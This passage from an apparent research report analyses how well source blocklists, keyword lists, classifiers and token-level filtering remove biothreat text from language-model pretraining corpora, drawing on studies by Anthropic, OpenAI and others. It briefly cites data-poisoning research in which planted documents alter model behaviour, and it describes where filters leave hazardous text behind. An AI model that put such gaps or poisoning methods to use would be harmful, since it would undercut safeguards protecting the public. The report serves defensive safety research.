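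Exact matching misses copies with small changes, such as a cover page added by a repository or errors from scanning a PDF. Matching on shared phrases finds more of them. Taylor and colleagues went further and removed any identical passage of at least 100 bytes, about a sentence or two, wherever it appeared. Such thorough removal also makes the blocklist's mistakes do more harm, because a harmless paper on a listed domain would disappear from every other site too.

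None of these methods can find a paraphrase. A lecture handout, for example, can explain a paper's method without sharing a sentence with it. Wettig and colleagues found that a web page's topic reveals little about its format. The relationship scored about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (either determines the other). Science on the web therefore appears in many formats besides academic papers. The score is an average over all topics, and it does not show how often an ordinary page contains the kind of detail that would make it biothreat text.

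### What the European disclosure rules will show

Outsiders may soon know more about which domains developers use. In its July 2025 template for public summaries of training content, the European Commission asks developers of general-purpose models to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much content came from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains.

For a corpus like the one Wettig and colleagues studied, the top 10% would be about 1.5 million domains. That is 80 times the number of domains with more than 1,000 documents, so nearly all the domains on the list would have 1,000 documents or fewer. The list would still leave out over 13 million domains. If 3.8% of those were academic, as in Longpre and colleagues' random sample, it would omit about 500,000 academic sites.

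A list of domain names can show whether a developer scraped a particular publisher or archive, but not whether copies of its papers came from elsewhere. Calculating density or coverage would also require the number of hazardous documents on each domain.

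## A source check on extremist text in a web corpus

No one has published a count of hazardous biology text by web domain, but Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) made a small one for extremist documents and hate speech. In *Beyond the pale*, they searched a sample of the Dolma corpus for such text, looked up which domains it came from, and concluded that domain data are of limited use for screening it out. If the same were true of biology, it would be a strong argument against domain blocklists, but their conclusion rests on very few documents.

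### Searching 200,000 documents

Dolma is an open corpus built for language model research. It contains 4.37 billion documents, of which 3.73 billion are web pages (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, *Dolma*, 2024). Nikolaev and Mattheis drew 200,000 documents at random, about one in 22,000.

Four language models classified every document by whether it met a definition of extremism. Three prompts each used a different definition, and a fourth combined them. The British government's definition covers ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's rights or liberal democracy. J.M. Berger's covers the belief that one's own group can succeed or survive only through hostile action against another. Alex Schmid's lists typical traits, such as intolerance and a willingness to use violence. A fifth model, GPT-4o mini, rechecked the documents the others flagged.

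| Model | Flagged with the combined prompt | Still flagged after the recheck | Share that passed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,262 | 280 | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 986 | 274 | 28% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 526 | 241 | 46% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 390 | 217 | 56% |

Llama's results are the least reliable. The model flagged more documents under Berger's definition alone (1,356) than under the combined prompt, which should catch everything that any single definition does.

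The first counts differ by a factor of three, but after the recheck they all lie between 0.11% and 0.14% of the sample. They agree partly because the same model made the final decision each time. Nikolaev and Mattheis did not check the documents that the models had not flagged, since extremist text is so rare that they would learn little from a small random sample. They therefore treat their estimate as a lower bound.

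Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, then read 30 documents that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition. Mattheis judged ten of the 30 to be extremist and six to be hate speech without an extremist narrative. Of the other 14, four were news reports about extremism or terrorism, four were problematic in other ways, and four could not be judged without more context on local politics. One promoted extreme ideas as mainstream, and one was harmless.

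About half of the 30 documents read were harmful, so Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that the whole sample holds about 100 harmful documents, or one in 2,000. Because only 30 were read, the true share of harmful documents among Gemma's 217 could be from 36% to 70% (a calculated 95% interval), or about 80 to 150 documents.

Broader definitions give much higher figures. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), which covers 3 million web pages, reports that 4.1% of those from Common Crawl were toxic in some way and 0.24% contained ideological harm. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites an earlier estimate for hate speech in Common Crawl of 4% to 5%, or 17.78% if a single hateful phrase is enough to count. The choice of definition matters as much here as it did for the coronavirus papers in CORD-19.

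### The domains behind the harmful documents

Nikolaev and Mattheis report that the 16 harmful documents each came from a different domain. Most of the openly extremist sites had only one document in the full sample, harmful or not. More of the harmful documents came from comments on message boards and general information sites than from openly extremist sites.

The exception was a notorious discussion forum that they checked separately because they knew it was in Dolma. Five documents in the sample came from it, which they took as a sign that some domain filtering would have been worthwhile. They do not report how many of the five were harmful.

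The list of domains in the paper's appendix does not quite confirm the count of 16. It has 16 rows, but one is the forum, and another, a think tank's site, seems to match the text that Mattheis coded as mainstreaming. That leaves 14 domains for 16 harmful texts. The paper does not pair texts with domains, but the two texts without an obvious match both read like Reddit replies, and Dolma includes Reddit as a separate collection. If both came from Reddit, one source supplied two of the 16 texts.

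Three of the 14 domains are also blogs on the same hosting service, which a count by registered domain would treat as one source.

Counts from such a small sample are weak evidence of how large a site is in the full corpus. A domain with 1,000 documents in Dolma would have less than a 5% chance of appearing in the sample. Scaling up from the forum's five documents gives an estimate of about 110,000 in the full corpus, with a plausible range of 35,000 to 255,000 (calculated). Adding the forum's domain to a blocklist would have removed all of them.

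The 14 domains have 22 documents in the sample. If 14 of those are the harmful ones, the density is at least 64%. This high figure may overstate the case for blocking the domains, since each is on the list only because a harmful document from it turned up. A site with one document in the sample therefore gets a density of 100%, even if the rest of its pages are harmless.

Soldaini and colleagues had also already filtered Dolma partly by source, excluding 26,123 Reddit communities by name. Some were banned communities, and others had adult-content tags on more than 10% of their posts. A biology blocklist might use a similar density threshold. They also removed individual sentences that a classifier scored as hateful or sexual. Removing concentrated sources first makes the harmful text in a corpus look more spread out than it was before filtering.

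### What 16 documents can rule out

Suppose that one domain holds a share p of all the harmful text, and that a team confirms n harmful documents chosen at random. The chance that at most one of them comes from that domain is

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The first term is the chance of finding no documents from the domain, and the second is the chance of finding exactly one. For a domain with 10% of the harmful text and 16 confirmed documents, the terms are 0.185 and 0.329, so the domain would go unnoticed about 51% of the time.

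The chance falls to 5% when p is about 26%. So if all 16 documents did come from different domains, then at 95% confidence no single domain has more than about 26% of the harmful text. With 14 documents from 14 domains, the limit is about 30%. The table gives the calculated chance of missing a domain in this way.

| Domain's share of the harmful text | 14 documents | 16 documents | 100 documents |
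|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99% | 74% |
| 5% | 85% | 81% | 4% |
| 10% | 58% | 51% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 14% | close to 0 |
| 30% | 5% | 3% | close to 0 |

The check could easily miss a source such as the forum. If all five of the forum's documents were harmful and the sample held 100 harmful documents in all, the forum would account for 5% of them, but 16 harmful documents chosen at random would include none from the forum 44% of the time.

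The check is even weaker at detecting harmful text concentrated in a group of domains, which a blocklist could also cover. Suppose 100 domains of equal size held half of all the harmful text, and the rest was scattered so widely that no two documents shared a domain. All 16 documents would still come from different domains, as they did in the check, 74% of the time. Even if the 100 domains held all the harmful text, so that a short blocklist could remove all of it, this would happen 28% of the time.

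These calculations treat the 16 as a random sample of all the harmful text in Dolma, but the 16 come from what Gemma flagged, and Gemma flagged the fewest documents of the four models. If Gemma tended to miss harmful text in long comment threads, for example, the 16 would underrepresent the sites that host those threads.

Nikolaev and Mattheis could have learned much more by looking up the domains of all 217 documents that passed the recheck, which would have taken no further reading. At the rate Mattheis found, about 116 of those documents are probably harmful. If that many were confirmed, a domain holding 5% of the harmful documents would have had only a 2% chance of appearing fewer than twice.

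### What carries over to biology

Anyone can write a hateful comment, and it can do harm without being accurate. In *Travelling tokens*, Peeters, Tuters and colleagues found that extreme vocabulary from an anonymous forum later appeared in the comment section of a right-wing news site. Domain lists are badly suited to this kind of text because a domain's name may indicate what its owner publishes, but not what readers write in the comments.

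Biothreat text must be technically sound to be materially helpful, and few people can write it. Most of them publish in journals or on preprint servers, so there is a record of where each paper appeared. Dolma has 38.8 million academic papers in one named collection, which makes up 0.9% of its documents, but it has no comparable collection of extremist writing. If the academic collection held 30% of Dolma's biothreat text, even a check of 16 biothreat documents would probably reveal it, since there would be only a 3% chance that one or none of them came from that collection. The extremist result is therefore weak evidence that biothreat text is equally scattered.

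Forum answers and other text derived from papers are more similar to the extremist text, since a domain list misses them for the same reason it misses hateful comments. How much these pages matter depends on whether they keep the papers' practical detail, and the extremist study cannot show whether they do.

The four news reports that the models wrongly flagged resemble the pandemic stories that O'Brien and colleagues' filter caught, so counting flagged documents by domain would again make news sites look worse than they are.

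None of the 30 documents was jihadist propaganda. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms with strict rules may have removed such material before it could be crawled. This is possible, but with a sample of only 30, jihadist propaganda could still make up as much as about 10% of the flagged text. There is little reason to expect a similar effect for biology papers, because journals have hardly ever withheld one over dual-use concerns.

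### How large a biology test would have to be

A similar test for biology would need more confirmed documents, and finding them would require searching a much larger sample if the target text is rarer. The table shows what is needed for a 95% chance of finding at least two documents from a domain with a given share of the hazardous text. All figures are calculated and assume that the search misses nothing.

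| Domain's share | Confirmed documents needed | Sample if 1 in 2,000 is hazardous | Sample if 1 in 10,000 is | Sample if 1 in 100,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 92,000 | 460,000 | 4.6 million |
| 5% | 93 | 186,000 | 930,000 | 9.3 million |
| 1% | 473 | 946,000 | 4.7 million | 47 million |

Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that one in 10,000 documents is extremist text. The rate for biothreat text is unknown. If it were the same, their sample of 200,000 documents would contain only about 20 biothreat documents, and if it were one in 100,000, the sample would contain about two.

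It would be more efficient to define a group of specialist sources at the start than to look for repeated domains. A developer mainly wants to know the coverage of the group as a whole. A team could estimate that to within 10 percentage points with only about 100 confirmed documents, or to within five with about 400. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, finding 100 means searching a million.

Expert reading is harder to scale than automated filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues have already run on more than 400 million documents. In the extremist study, the first model and the recheck both wrongly flagged about 100 harmless documents per 200,000. At the same false-alarm rate, experts checking a biology filter's results would read about 500 harmless documents for every 100 hazardous ones if one document in 10,000 were hazardous, and about 5,000 if one in 100,000 were.

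A filter like O'Brien and colleagues' may recognise papers more readily than other text, and a larger sample would not correct this. The team would also need experts to read some unflagged documents, mainly pages about biology, where the filter is more likely to have missed something.

A biology test would also be harder for outsiders to check. Nikolaev and Mattheis printed all 30 texts and named the domains, so a reader can see that the list does not match the count of 16. A biology team could safely publish only totals for each kind of source. To check those totals, a second group of experts would have to get access to the documents and classify them independently.

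## What a model learns from hazardous text that remains

Blocking the specialist sources in the invented corpus leaves 30,000 hazardous documents, which state 500 of the 1,000 hazardous facts. If each document states one fact, a model trained on them sees each remaining fact about 60 times on average. If it needs hundreds of repetitions to learn a fact, the block works much better than one would expect from its 70% coverage. If a few dozen are enough, the model still learns up to half of the 1,000 facts.

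### How often a model has to read a fact

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counts the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right with about ten such documents and over 55% with about 10,000. The researchers then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong.

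A model learns much less when few relevant documents remain than when many do, but answering 25% of questions correctly is still a lot if the answers are hazardous. The document counts also overstate how often the model had read the fact. When the team checked 300 of the documents by hand, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, so only about three in ten relevant documents state the fact.

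Later experiments control the number of readings by planting invented facts in the training text. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters improved quickly over the first 300 readings of a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. At sixty readings, a model has learned something but is still improving quickly, so every further copy helps.

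Models also learn facts better from varied wording. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training existing models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on new facts. Models that read the same statement repeatedly often gave roughly correct but inexact answers, while those that read varied restatements were better able to apply the fact. A model therefore probably learns less from exact copies, which deduplication removes, than from the paraphrases in lecture notes and forum answers, which deduplication leaves in place. Scattered pages may teach a model more than their number suggests, provided they keep the practical detail.

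Larger models seem to need less exposure to facts to learn them. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that two models with 6 to 7 billion parameters needed far less exposure than one with about a billion before they encoded facts in a simple, regular way. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but *FictionalQA* (2025) summarises several earlier studies that point in the same direction.

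### A possible threshold

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, make the best case that a model learns almost nothing from a type of text when only a little of it remains in the training data. They mixed invented biographies into web text and varied the proportion. A model with 70 million parameters, given 320,000 biographies, learned almost none of them when they made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given 1.28 million biographies, scored near zero when they made up 30% of the text or less, and about 80% when they made up 40%.

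Longer training hardly helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model gains most by storing whatever improves its predictions most often, so it leaves out facts that rarely come up. They found similar jumps in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and also for a skill, calculating the slope of a line.

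Biothreat text will never make up 30% of a corpus, but that 30% is spread across biographies of hundreds of thousands of people. According to Gu and colleagues, learning depends on how often each fact appears. Dividing the shares by the number of biographies gives a threshold per person of about one token in 1.1 to 1.3 million for the smaller model and one in 3.2 to 4.3 million for the larger one (calculated), so a larger model can learn rarer facts.

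In the invented corpus, a fact stated 60 times in passages of 100 tokens would take up about one token in 230 million, assuming 1,400 tokens per document. That is 50 to 70 times rarer than the larger model's threshold. Models with hundreds of times as many parameters might still learn it, but results from two small models are a poor basis for predicting whether they would.

Developers can also push a fact over the threshold unintentionally. Gu and colleagues' models learned more when the researchers rephrased the biographies into compact forms and added these to the training text, and they note that developers already rephrase their most informative text several times. If a hazardous passage remains in text that a developer rates highly, the model will train on it more often too.

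Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in training data to change a model's behaviour, suggests that the number of times a model is trained on a text matters more than the text's share of the data. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of planted documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models and corpora grow. But attackers write these documents to have a strong effect, so the results are weak evidence about how a model learns an ordinary fact.

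### Leaving part of the target text in

The most direct evidence comes from experiments designed so that a filter misses some of the text it should remove. The share missed is one minus the filter's coverage, so the results also apply to a source blocklist.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. When the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, the model's Spanish improved quickly. This result probably exaggerates the danger of leaving a small amount of hazardous text in the training data, because a filter that missed 1% still left about 7 million tokens of Spanish (calculated), and the same words and grammar recur in every story. A hazardous fact might appear in only a few documents.

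Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used more realistic subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens on four specialist subjects, including virology. In one test they labelled only half of the data, so the filter missed half of the specialist text. The filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model did after 85% of its training.

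Removing half of the text evidently achieved little, although the 85% figure overstates how much specialist knowledge remained, because a model learns from ordinary prose much of what it needs to predict a virology paper. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, models trained without any stories on one topic still scored 65% on it by the same measure. Virology also remained fairly common in the corpus, at about 20 million tokens, or 0.12%. That is 40 times the hazardous share left in the invented corpus after blocking (calculated).

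Both teams propose gradient routing, a way to limit what a model learns from unlabelled text. The developer sets aside a small part of the model. Labelled target text changes only or mainly that part, which the developer deletes after training. Unlabelled target text can change the whole model, but in practice it mostly changes the part that already specialises in the subject. When Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the final model had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens.

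Roland and colleagues' version, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives each subject its own removable module. With half the labels missing, GRAM lowered the 85% figure to 60%. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes these results as preliminary and says that none of the company's production models use GRAM.

With routing, a developer could label text from a list of dense sources instead of removing it, and rely on training to also route some of the unlabelled hazardous text scattered elsewhere. These tests don't show how well that would work, because the unlabelled text came from the same collections as the labelled text. A forum answer differs from a journal paper much more than two virology papers differ from each other, so a model that had learned to route papers might not route the forum answer.

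A second experiment by Shilov and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using the encyclopedia's own topic labels. A filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment left the model weaker in biology than a filter that removed only biology articles, so the model had learned some biology from the neighbouring articles. Routing, with only the biology articles labelled, weakened the model's biology more than either filter did and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the wider filter, with a penalty equal to about 5% of training compute.

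### Hazardous passages inside benign documents

The Wikipedia result suggests a third pattern besides concentration and diffusion: a hazardous passage within an otherwise benign document. For example, a 9,600-token review article might contain one hazardous paragraph of 150 tokens. Deleting the article removes 63 benign tokens for each hazardous one, while keeping it leaves the whole paragraph in the corpus. Removing whole sources or documents is too coarse for such cases.

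Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering individual tokens. Their models were too small to show dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained a classifier to mark medical tokens in a web corpus selected for educational text. In one version, the model still received the marked tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. The other version also replaced each marked token with a placeholder. They compared both versions with a filter that removes whole documents, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

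At the largest size, the model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. When placeholders replaced individual tokens instead, the model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. A weaker document classifier doesn't obviously explain the difference, since it scored higher on its own test than the token classifier did on its test. Much of what the models learned about medicine therefore probably came from passages in documents that were mainly about something else.

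The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest (calculated), so the figure of 7,000 comes from extrapolating the trend for unfiltered models well below the smallest one trained. Rathi and Radford prepared their medical test text with the same labelling method they used to train the token filter, which favours that filter. Models with either kind of filter scored close to guessing on one of two medical exams, while token filtering lowered scores more than the other kind did on the second exam.

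Medicine also comes up in ordinary prose far more often than weapons-related biology. One of Rathi and Radford's sample documents, an article on growing vegetables without soil, mentions food poisoning. A model learns a little medicine from a passing mention like that, but a hazardous passage would have to be longer and more practical to count as biothreat text. The medical experiment doesn't show how common such passages are.

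A model can still build up knowledge from short fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

### Whether larger models learn more from the remainder

Filtering appears to work better as models grow. Rathi and Radford found this for both token and document filtering, and Roland and colleagues found it in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with the evidence that larger models need fewer readings to learn a text.

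The two findings are compatible because both studies measured the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size, and that gap can widen while both models improve. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger filtered models predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but they improved more slowly with size than the unfiltered models. A filtered model's usefulness to an attacker depends on what it has learned, not on how far it lags behind an unfiltered model that nobody released.

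Rathi and Radford also tested how much labelling errors matter by flipping some labels at random, in models with up to 521 million parameters. The first errors weakened the filtering most, and further ones made less difference. Missing slightly more text therefore harms a good filter more than a poor one. As a remedy, they tried setting the filter to remove nearly everything suspicious, which reduced the models' ability in medicine further but also made them worse at other subjects.

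They warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently large model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that remain in its training data. None of these experiments shows such a reversal, but their largest model has 5 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest models in use.

### What a model can infer from benign biology

A filter can only remove what somebody has written down. If a hazardous conclusion follows from two harmless findings in separate papers, a capable model might reach it even if no document in the corpus states it. Removing both papers would prevent this, but the same reasoning would justify removing much of ordinary biology. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to cleanly separate harmful and useful capabilities that overlap substantially.

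Language models can make some inferences of this kind. Rathi and Radford cite a 2024 paper by Treutlein and colleagues, which reports that models can infer and describe a pattern even when it is scattered in pieces across their training data. This is evidence that models have the general ability, but it doesn't show them using it on hazardous biology.

The filtering experiments suggest that models of modest size infer little of the filtered-out material from the biology that remains. O'Brien and colleagues' weakly filtered model was trained on plenty of benign biology, yet scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio when it could not see the answer options. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were also trained on biology and did no better than chance on at least one medical exam. But these models had 2 to 7 billion parameters and answered directly, so the results are weak evidence about what a much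 larger model could work out by reasoning at length.

More detailed evidence comes from models trained on protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, excluding all viral proteins from the training data for some of them. They tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. On viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the unfiltered models did (95% interval: 13% to 60%). On other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

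So perhaps a third of the benefit of scale carried over from non-viral data. This estimate is based on one training run per model, and some of the benefit may have come from close relatives of viral proteins, which this version of the filter left in. Excluding some viral families had little effect on predictions for the others, which suggests that the models relied mainly on each family's own data and generalised little between families.

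These results are only weak evidence about language models. A protein model carries over statistical regularities from one set of sequences to another, whereas a language model would have to combine findings from different papers into a practical conclusion. Rathi and Radford point out that a filtered model that has to work out an answer instead of recalling it would need to write out a good deal of reasoning first, which would give monitoring software more chances to detect it.

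## Blocking sources, reading documents and the loss of benign science

A developer can filter out biothreat text by source, vocabulary or content. Each method requires different knowledge and leaves different documents in the training data.

| Method | What the developer must know | Benign text it removes | Hazardous text it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source exclusion | Which sources hold the hazard, and where each document came from | Everything else from those sources | Copies, paraphrases and original text on unlisted sources |
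| Keyword blocklist | Which terms are common in hazardous text and rare elsewhere | Documents that use the terms in passing | Explanations in plain words or other languages |
| Document classifier | Examples of hazardous and harmless text | Documents that resemble the hazardous examples | Hazardous text unlike the examples |

A developer can apply a source list before extracting any text, whereas a keyword list or a classifier needs the text first. This saves little computing, since O'Brien and colleagues used under 1% of their training compute to build and run a keyword list and a classifier. None of the three methods can remove one hazardous paragraph from an otherwise harmless article. That requires a finer filter, such as the token-level one that Rathi and Radford tested.

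### The methods on the invented corpus

The invented corpus has one billion documents, 100,000 of them hazardous. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones, wherever they come from. The keyword list's rates in the next table are from O'Brien and colleagues, whose list flagged 8.42% of web documents and caught 98% of the proxy documents in a test.

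| Method | Hazardous removed | Hazardous left | Benign removed | Benign lost per hazardous one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the core | 20,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 4 |
| Exclude all specialist sources | 70,000 | 30,000 | 19.9 million | 285 |
| Keyword blocklist | 98,000 | 2,000 | 84 million | about 860 |
| Classify everything | 95,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 million | 11 |
| Classify specialist sources only | 66,500 | 33,500 | 20,000 | 0.3 |
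| Classify everything and exclude the core | 96,000 | 4,000 | 1.08 million | 11 |

The classifier removes more hazardous text than blocking every specialist source would, and it removes a twentieth as much benign text. Keyword lists need not do as badly as the keyword figures suggest, because O'Brien and colleagues were looking for proxy knowledge, a much broader category than biothreat text. A shorter list would remove fewer benign documents but would probably miss more hazardous ones.

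A developer can also use a source list to decide where to run a classifier. Running it only on the specialist sources means processing 2% of the documents, or about 12% of the tokens if papers average 9,600 tokens and web pages 1,400. Removing the documents it flags eliminates nearly as much hazardous text as excluding the specialist sources entirely, and keeps almost all of their science. But this misses the 30,000 hazardous documents in other sources.

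Blocking the core adds little to a good classifier. With 95% recall, the classifier has already removed 19,000 of the core's 20,000 hazardous documents, so the block removes only 1,000 more, along with about 80,000 benign ones. If the classifier's recall were only 50%, the block would remove 10,000 more hazardous documents for the same benign loss. For a source with density d, where the classifier has recall r, and ignoring the few benign documents it has already removed,

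benign documents lost per extra hazardous one = (1 − d) / d ÷ (1 − r).

A recall of 95% therefore multiplies the loss per hazardous document by 20, from 4 to 80 for the core and from 397 to about 7,900 for the other specialist sources. A recall of 50% only doubles the loss. Blocking a dense source is most useful to a developer who has reason to doubt the classifier.

### Why the errors will not fall evenly

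A uniform false-positive rate is unrealistic, because a classifier makes most of its mistakes on text that resembles hazardous material. It should almost never flag a recipe, but it may flag many papers on vaccines. If the rate is 4% in specialist sources and 0.02% elsewhere, the classifier still removes about a million benign documents in total, but 797,000 of them come from specialist sources, compared with 20,000 at the uniform rate. At these rates, classifying only specialist sources removes 12 benign documents for each hazardous one, compared with 0.3 in the table.

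Uneven errors also change the case for blocking the core. If the classifier already removes half of the core's benign documents by mistake, the block removes only 40,000 more. However, recall is probably highest in the core too, since developers tend to train classifiers on specialist papers. At 99% recall there, the block would remove only 200 more hazardous documents, and it would again remove 200 benign ones for each. Most of the hazardous documents the classifier misses would then be on ordinary pages, which a source list doesn't cover either.

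### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several classifiers on real training data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic. They were trying to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They count six methods but list five, two of which have two versions.

| Classifier | How it judges a document | What runs it | F1 score |
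|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A model trained on labelled examples scores it | A small language model | 0.94 |
| Prompted (two versions) | A model checks it against written rules on harmful content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 for the better version |
| Holdout loss (two versions) | It is suspect if a model primed with harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lower |
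| FastText | A simple program weighs single words and pairs of adjacent words | Far less computing than the small model | Lower |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely it uses names from a list | The least computing of all | Not scored |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. It wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from the WMDP benchmark.

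A filter with a high F1 score on such a test can still be imprecise on a real corpus. If half of the test documents were harmful, and precision and recall were both 0.94, the classifier would have wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a corpus where one document in 10,000 is hazardous, it would remove about 640 benign documents for each hazardous one (calculated). The true ratio should be lower, because the harmless test documents were all about science, and most web pages are easier to tell apart from weapons material.

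Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole corpus would have taken too much computing, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier for that. They also tried adding the prompted classifier as a second step and, separately, using the list of named entities to flag documents in parallel. For each filter, they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

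The two-step filter failed, slightly raising scores on the harmful questions even though it included the classifier with the highest F1 score. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that a short set of rules may not capture what counts as harmful. The synthetic test may also have favoured the prompted classifier because the same model wrote the documents. The failure is a reason to be cautious about any attempt to locate biothreat text that relies on a prompted model's judgement, including the bioRxiv screening.

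Adding the list of named entities did not bring a consistent gain either, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most documents that used those names. A list of sources might be just as redundant, but the experiment did not test one.

The team therefore chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Filtering removed a third of the margin over guessing. If the published errors of 0.4 points are standard errors, the true reduction in that margin is probably between 22% and 44% (calculated). The filtered model showed no significant loss on any benign test, including prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. The mathematics results were noisy, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others.

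This is good evidence that a classifier can remove some weapons knowledge without obvious damage, but the effect is modest. Filtering removed a third of the model's margin, which was small to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed between about half and nearly all of their models' margin, depending on the test. The difference may come from the models, the questions or how much text each team removed. Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the corpus they removed, so it is hard to tell which.

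They also give no breakdown by source. They checked samples of flagged documents and found them correctly flagged, but do not say how many they read or whether these were papers, web pages or something else. A table of the flagged documents by domain and dataset would have required no further training and would be direct evidence of where a major developer's classifier finds CBRN text.

### What developers say they do

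OpenAI has described one measure that acts on whole datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text taken from several biology-related datasets when it prepared the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. It also reused the CBRN filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o.

Halving the biology data seems to have had little effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same method as for gpt-oss, so that refusals would not distort the scores. They expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology, but its results were in line with its general ability.

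This is weak evidence against source exclusion, because half of a dataset can still contain most of its facts. If a developer drops half of the documents at random, a fact that appeared in five documents has a 97% chance of remaining in at least one (calculated). In the invented corpus, halving the specialist sources would remove about 10 million benign documents and leave 65,000 hazardous ones. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that affect biology scores. We can learn little about the CBRN filter itself from the comparison, because Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's training data went through it too.

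OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions the same filter in its paragraph on training data and says it targeted hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular. The paragraph doesn't specify whether the filter relies on sources, keywords or a model that reads each document.

Anthropic's descriptions of its released models are even more general. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's methods of cleaning and filtering data. Anthropic uses the same phrase for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. The classification could be for quality, hazard or both. Neither statement mentions a list of excluded sources, but both are too brief to rule one out.

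Developers have commercial reasons to say so little. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and worked on O'Brien and colleagues' study, told Fortune that companies keep their pretraining methods secret because of competition and copyright risk (Goldman (2025), *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). Copyright makes a list of excluded sources especially awkward to publish, since readers could use it to guess which sources the developer kept.

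### Biological sequences come with labels

Sources are much easier to exclude when a model learns from DNA or protein sequences. Public databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, so a developer can exclude every viral sequence with a query. Maiwald and colleagues recount that the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This made predictions about mutations in viral proteins much worse but changed predictions for other proteins little.

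Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how broad such an exclusion needs to be. They removed nested groups of entries from a protein database that held 49.9 million.

| What they removed | Entries | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|
| Viral families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Viral families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
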